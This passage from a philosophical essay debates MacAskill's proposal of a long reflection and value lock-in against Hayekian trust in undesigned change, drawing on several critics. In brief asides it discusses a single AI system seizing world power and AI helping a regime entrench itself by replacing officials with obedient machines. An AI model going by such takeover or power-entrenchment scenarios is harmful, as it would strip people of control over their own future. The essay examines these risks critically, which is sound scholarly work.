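The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, accuses MacAskill and his movement of claiming an authority to legislate for humanity that nobody has given them. He points out that most of MacAskill's examples of long-lasting lock-in resulted from conquest. The people who tried to lock in values for centuries were mainly imperialists, colonialists and religious monopolists, and Schliesser thinks this should have made MacAskill warier of the project.

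In his later post for Crooked Timber, Schliesser distinguishes wanting a plurality of values from accepting that many people hold closed-minded views and intend to keep them. He draws on the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, who thinks people care less about choosing their own ends than about not having to serve ends they find repugnant. If a movement promotes such ends and hardly seems to notice objectors, Schliesser expects indignation, then political resistance and worse.

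He grants that MacAskill means well and proposes nothing illegal. Publishing a proposal is also different from legislating. Benjamin Lay, the Quaker whose campaign against slavery MacAskill admires, had no mandate from anyone. The objection is much stronger against an assembly that could enforce its conclusions. A worldwide vote might give the assembly the consent of people alive today, but people not yet born could not take part.

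Future people do not consent to undesigned change either. Nobody will have asked people in the year 3000 whether they wanted the values that commerce, fashion and war left to them. They can reasonably ask earlier generations to leave them able to change what they inherit, and a final verdict would take that ability away.

The rules of a morally exploratory world raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. A strict religious community may want to keep its children from hearing rival ideas, and it would see a right to free speech as an attack. The people who write the rules must decide how closed a community may be, and no answer will satisfy every community. *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, a scholarly review, notes that openness is itself a controversial value and that future generations may regret it. The reviewer still thinks that keeping options open is the most prudent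 way to respect their autonomy.

### Whether reflection would bring agreement

A convened reflection meant to end in a single answer relies on the assumption that people's views will converge if they think for long enough. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) call this assumption the Axiom of Rational Convergence in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*. They compare it to Euclid's rule about parallel lines. Mathematicians can replace that rule and get a different but consistent geometry, and they think AI researchers can likewise drop the assumption of convergence and still have a workable theory of safe AI.

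Leibo and colleagues argue mainly against an influential proposal from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted AI to pursue what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". On this view, present disagreements are largely mistakes that better thinking would remove. Leibo and colleagues treat them as lasting, and cite research in which disagreements survive more education, information and time to think. They borrow an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing together a huge quilt of many colors. The patches are communities with different norms, and courts, legislatures and habits of compromise hold them together. Leibo and colleagues want AI designers to ask how people with different values can live together.

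Stocker reaches a similar view through the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. He notes that classical and Christian ideals have shared a culture for two thousand years, but nobody has built a state on the classical ideal without systematically breaking Christian moral rules. If several ways of life are good but incompatible, even a perfect inquiry would end with a list of options.

This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from people with ordinary lives and schooling, so it cannot show what would happen after thousands of years of careful inquiry, which nobody could test. Leibo and colleagues also rely on research into customs whose followers do not understand their purpose, including the Lille wheel experiment, which later versions only partly confirmed. They accept that better information and deliberation can settle some disagreements.

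The long reflection does not need convergence, since MacAskill could imagine it ending in a compromise. But if views never converge, a single binding verdict will always impose some people's values on others. Leibo and colleagues' alternative also has fixed points, so it does not support critics who reject every designed limit on values. They say that institutions that let different communities live together often depend on shared procedures and on condemning extreme acts such as war crimes. They defend these as practical necessities that people built over time, not as timeless truths.

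### Locking in as little as possible

Vallinder takes a position between the two camps. He would lock in only the features of society that prevent further, undesirable lock-in and that help people reach good outcomes they might never have designed. Once people lock in a feature, it no longer faces competition, so even one that works perfectly now may fail when conditions change. Like MacAskill, he expects later generations to find some of today's values badly mistaken.

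He also explains why people who trust undesigned change might want some protection for it. Drawing on a study of artificial general intelligence (AI that could do nearly everything people can), he lists ways in which values have changed in the past and asks whether they would continue:

- States compete, but a world government could end that competition.
- Leaders die and their successors choose differently. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks this did more than anything else to change ideology in the Soviet Union and communist China. An AI system that governed for a regime would not die.
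- New technology favors new values, as farming favored hierarchy, but at some point there may be no important technology left to discover.
- Rebels succeed when soldiers and officials join them, but a regime could replace both with obedient machines.

Under these conditions undesigned change would stop, and whoever held power would keep their values. A follower of Hayek who did nothing to prevent this would lose the process he wanted to protect.

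Hanson doubts that the danger is so great. He replies that firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values change a good deal, and that software decays too. He thinks MacAskill's worry depends on a single AI system suddenly becoming powerful enough to take over the world, which he considers unlikely. He also expects that a central body regulating competition among values would make them uniform much faster than the competition itself would. Vallinder partly shares this concern and suspects that even a democratic world government might leave too little room for competition. He repeats MacAskill's example that in early 2020, none of the world's almost two hundred governments allowed researchers to infect volunteers deliberately to test COVID-19 vaccines.

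History offers some support for keeping power divided. Vallinder cites historians who think that Europe industrialized first partly because no empire reunited it after Rome. Its rulers competed for skilled people, and persecuted thinkers could often move to another ruler's territory. Scholars still shared Latin and wrote to each other across borders, so good ideas could spread. Schliesser makes a similar point about China's Hundred Schools of Thought, a period of competing philosophies that MacAskill admires, noting that it is also known as the Warring States period. Nobody designed either arrangement, and both involved a great deal of war. People who want a morally exploratory world hope to have the variety without the fighting, which would probably take more design than either case had.

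Vallinder accepts that future technology may allow design to do better than cumulative cultural evolution, and he warns against believing too early that this has happened. He gives no test for whether it has, but the experiment on hidden functions in the previous section could supply part of one. The answer may differ from one norm to another. People could let design take over cassava preparation long before child-rearing, because the effects of preparing cassava are much easier to measure.

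The hardest part of his proposal concerns the few things people would lock in. A rule against dominant powers must be hard to change, or the first dominant power will change it. But a mistaken rule would then be just as hard to correct. Making the rule expire unless each generation renews it would reduce this risk, but it would also give an ambitious government a chance to get rid of it every thirty years.

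### Reform as part of a larger order

Hayek said it was hubris to claim to know the right direction of progress. His critics have turned this charge around in two ways. Writing for Cato Unbound, Sandefur objects that an order looks made or grown depending on our point of view, and he applies this objection to every deliberate reform. A company's new policy is an order from above to its employees, but in the whole economy it is one experiment among thousands. He imagines an architect who waits a year to see where students walk before paving the campus paths. A friend who admires Hayek then tells the architect to wait another year because the students have changed, and repeats this advice every year. If any reform can count as either design or evolution, nobody can use Hayek's theory to decide which reforms to avoid.

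On this reasoning, a convened reflection would be one more part of the undesigned history of human values. Philosophers and preachers have long tried to persuade the world, and an assembly would be a large, well-organized attempt to do the same.

The legal scholar John Hasnas replied in the same Cato Unbound debate that a constructed order has "a designated final decision maker" and a spontaneous order has none. Sandefur answered that such a person is hard to find even in a company, where the chief executive answers to the board, the board to shareholders, and all of them to customers. He is right that authority usually comes in layers, but Hasnas's test still helps if we ask whether people who disagree with a decision can go on living differently. Shoppers who dislike a company's policy can go elsewhere. An assembly that advised the world would leave people just as free, so Sandefur's reasoning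 applies to it. If an assembly bound the whole world with no appeal, nobody could try anything else, and its verdict could not be one experiment among many.

Hasnas also claims that customary law tends to produce fair rules, because unfair ones lead to conflict and so to lawsuits, which give judges a chance to improve them. He traces most oppressive rules to legislation. Sandefur's counterexamples are American slavery, which began as a practice before any law recognized it, and a nineteenth-century California rule that barred Chinese people from the courts. Judges made that rule by filling a gap in the existing law, much as Hayek recommended, and it prevented the lawsuits that might have corrected it. Sandefur adds that George Fitzhugh, a leading defender of slavery, warned abolitionists that nobody could foresee how new institutions would work. This was quite close to Burke's warning, so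 caution of this kind can serve whoever benefits from present arrangements.

Oakeshott's remark that Hayek had written a plan to resist all planning is another way to turn the charge around. According to VoegelinView, the remark is correct because Hayek defends emerging practices with a doctrine derived from abstract principles. "Leave values to evolve", as a policy for all of humanity over millions of years, is a doctrine of the same kind. It also includes a forecast that the undirected process will do better than the alternatives, though its supporters, like everyone else, have no experience of the next million years.

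Oakeshott's remark also points to a practical difficulty for supporters of undesigned change. Some people will want to convene a reflection, and if nobody stops them, it becomes part of undesigned change, so these supporters have no ground for calling it an intrusion. Stopping the reflection would require someone with the power to decide which attempts to change values are legitimate, and that is a large piece of design. Hayek's followers can escape the dilemma by opposing a convened reflection only with arguments, as they might oppose any experiment they expect to fail, and using force only against bodies that try to bind others. Advisory reflection could then go ahead.

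### A standpoint for trusting the process

To trust undesigned change, people need some idea of what it is good at producing. Sandefur compares undesigned change to biological evolution, which continues whether or not a particular lion eats a particular antelope and so gives the lion no guidance. He quotes Kukathas's objection that, on Hayek's premises, nobody can stand outside the evolutionary process to judge it. If evolution formed people's moral judgments as well as their customs, they have no independent standard for approving of either.

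Caldwell suggests two ways to read Hayek that avoid this problem. Hayek may have judged rules by their consequences for people's welfare, and written about evolution only to explain where rules come from. Or he may have made no moral claims, and only told planners that their methods would not achieve their own goals. The second reading works well for economics, because socialists and liberals both wanted to feed people. It does not apply to a dispute about values, where the two sides may not share a goal by which to measure success.

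Hasnas is more direct and names the value. He prefers spontaneous orders because he thinks they promote peaceful cooperation, and he holds that ethics has a foundation independent of social evolution, from which people can criticize any rule. The economist Daniel Klein, in the same debate, thinks that Hayek often wrote in code and that his real standard was liberty. These standards can conflict with each other and with Hayek's emphasis on growing populations. A society of obedient castes, for example, might be very peaceful but have little liberty. Someone who recommends undesigned change has to choose among such standards, and that choice is the kind of value judgment that a convened reflection would discuss.

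Supporters of reflection cannot judge values from outside their own either. MacAskill imagines a world in which the Nazis won. Their heirs would have reflected with the values the victory gave them, and might have approved of those values after a very long discussion. MacAskill's preference for change through reason and empathy is also a judgment based on his current values.

People on both sides can still judge by their current values, as Hayek thought critics of a single rule must. They can hold most of those values steady and ask how well a process has served them so far. Opponents of slavery, for example, can see that undesigned change sustained it for thousands of years and that arguments, boycotts, laws and war all helped to end it. By their values, neither unplanned change nor deliberate reform deserves unconditional trust. People who know that their values may be mistaken also have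 a reason to keep the means of correcting them, but a believer who is certain that God has already revealed how people should live may see no value in keeping the question open.
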